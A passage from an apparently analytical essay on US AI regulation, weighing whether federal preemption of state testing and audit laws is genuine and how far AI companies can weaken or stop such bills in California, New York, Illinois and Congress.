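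OpenAI's behavior suggests the opposite. Xinhua reported that on the day Newsom signed the audit laws, the company supported them and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. It was evidently willing to accept some state rules while it waited for federal ones, though helping a state register auditors is a small burden for a developer.

Under SB 53, California may designate a federal rule on incident reports that is at least roughly as strict as its own, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one. New York copied this provision, adding only that developers must send the state a copy of each report. Congress could write a similar clause for tests and audits, so that one evaluation satisfied every state. This would remove most of the duplication that companies complain about and leave state laws in force. Rejecting such a clause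 could show that the complaint about duplication was a pretext, because an opponent would then have to give some other reason for wanting the state laws gone, such as fear of what states might require next.

Preemption was probably a real dispute for the sponsors of the House bills and for most Democrats. The White House never offered to accept testing in return for preemption, so its push for preemption looks more like a goal in its own right.

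### Whether industry can stop a bill that leaders want

Google, Meta and OpenAI could not stop the California legislature from passing SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. It is unclear how much the companies influenced him, because eight House Democrats had also asked for a veto and he gave his own reasons. In New York, the industry had even less success with legislators, but the governor's negotiations removed most of the testing duties from the state's bill. In both states, companies got more of what they wanted once the decision moved from the legislature to one official, the governor.

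Congress has many more such offices, so a company that needs only one ally is more likely to find one there than in Sacramento. That makes industry influence plausible in Washington, but it doesn't show that companies used it to stop a mandate. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), but he was promoting his own law at the time. The state fights better support the milder claim that companies can weaken a bill they can't stop.

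AI companies' power to weaken these bills may be shrinking. Illinois adopted yearly audits less than a year after California dropped them, and by then OpenAI was asking for compulsory rules. The TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't show whether industry opposition can block a federal law, because the companies supported it. Industry didn't defeat a bill that both the legislature's leaders and the executive wanted in any of these cases. The proposed federal mandates have never had the support of both, even during the September 2026 talks.
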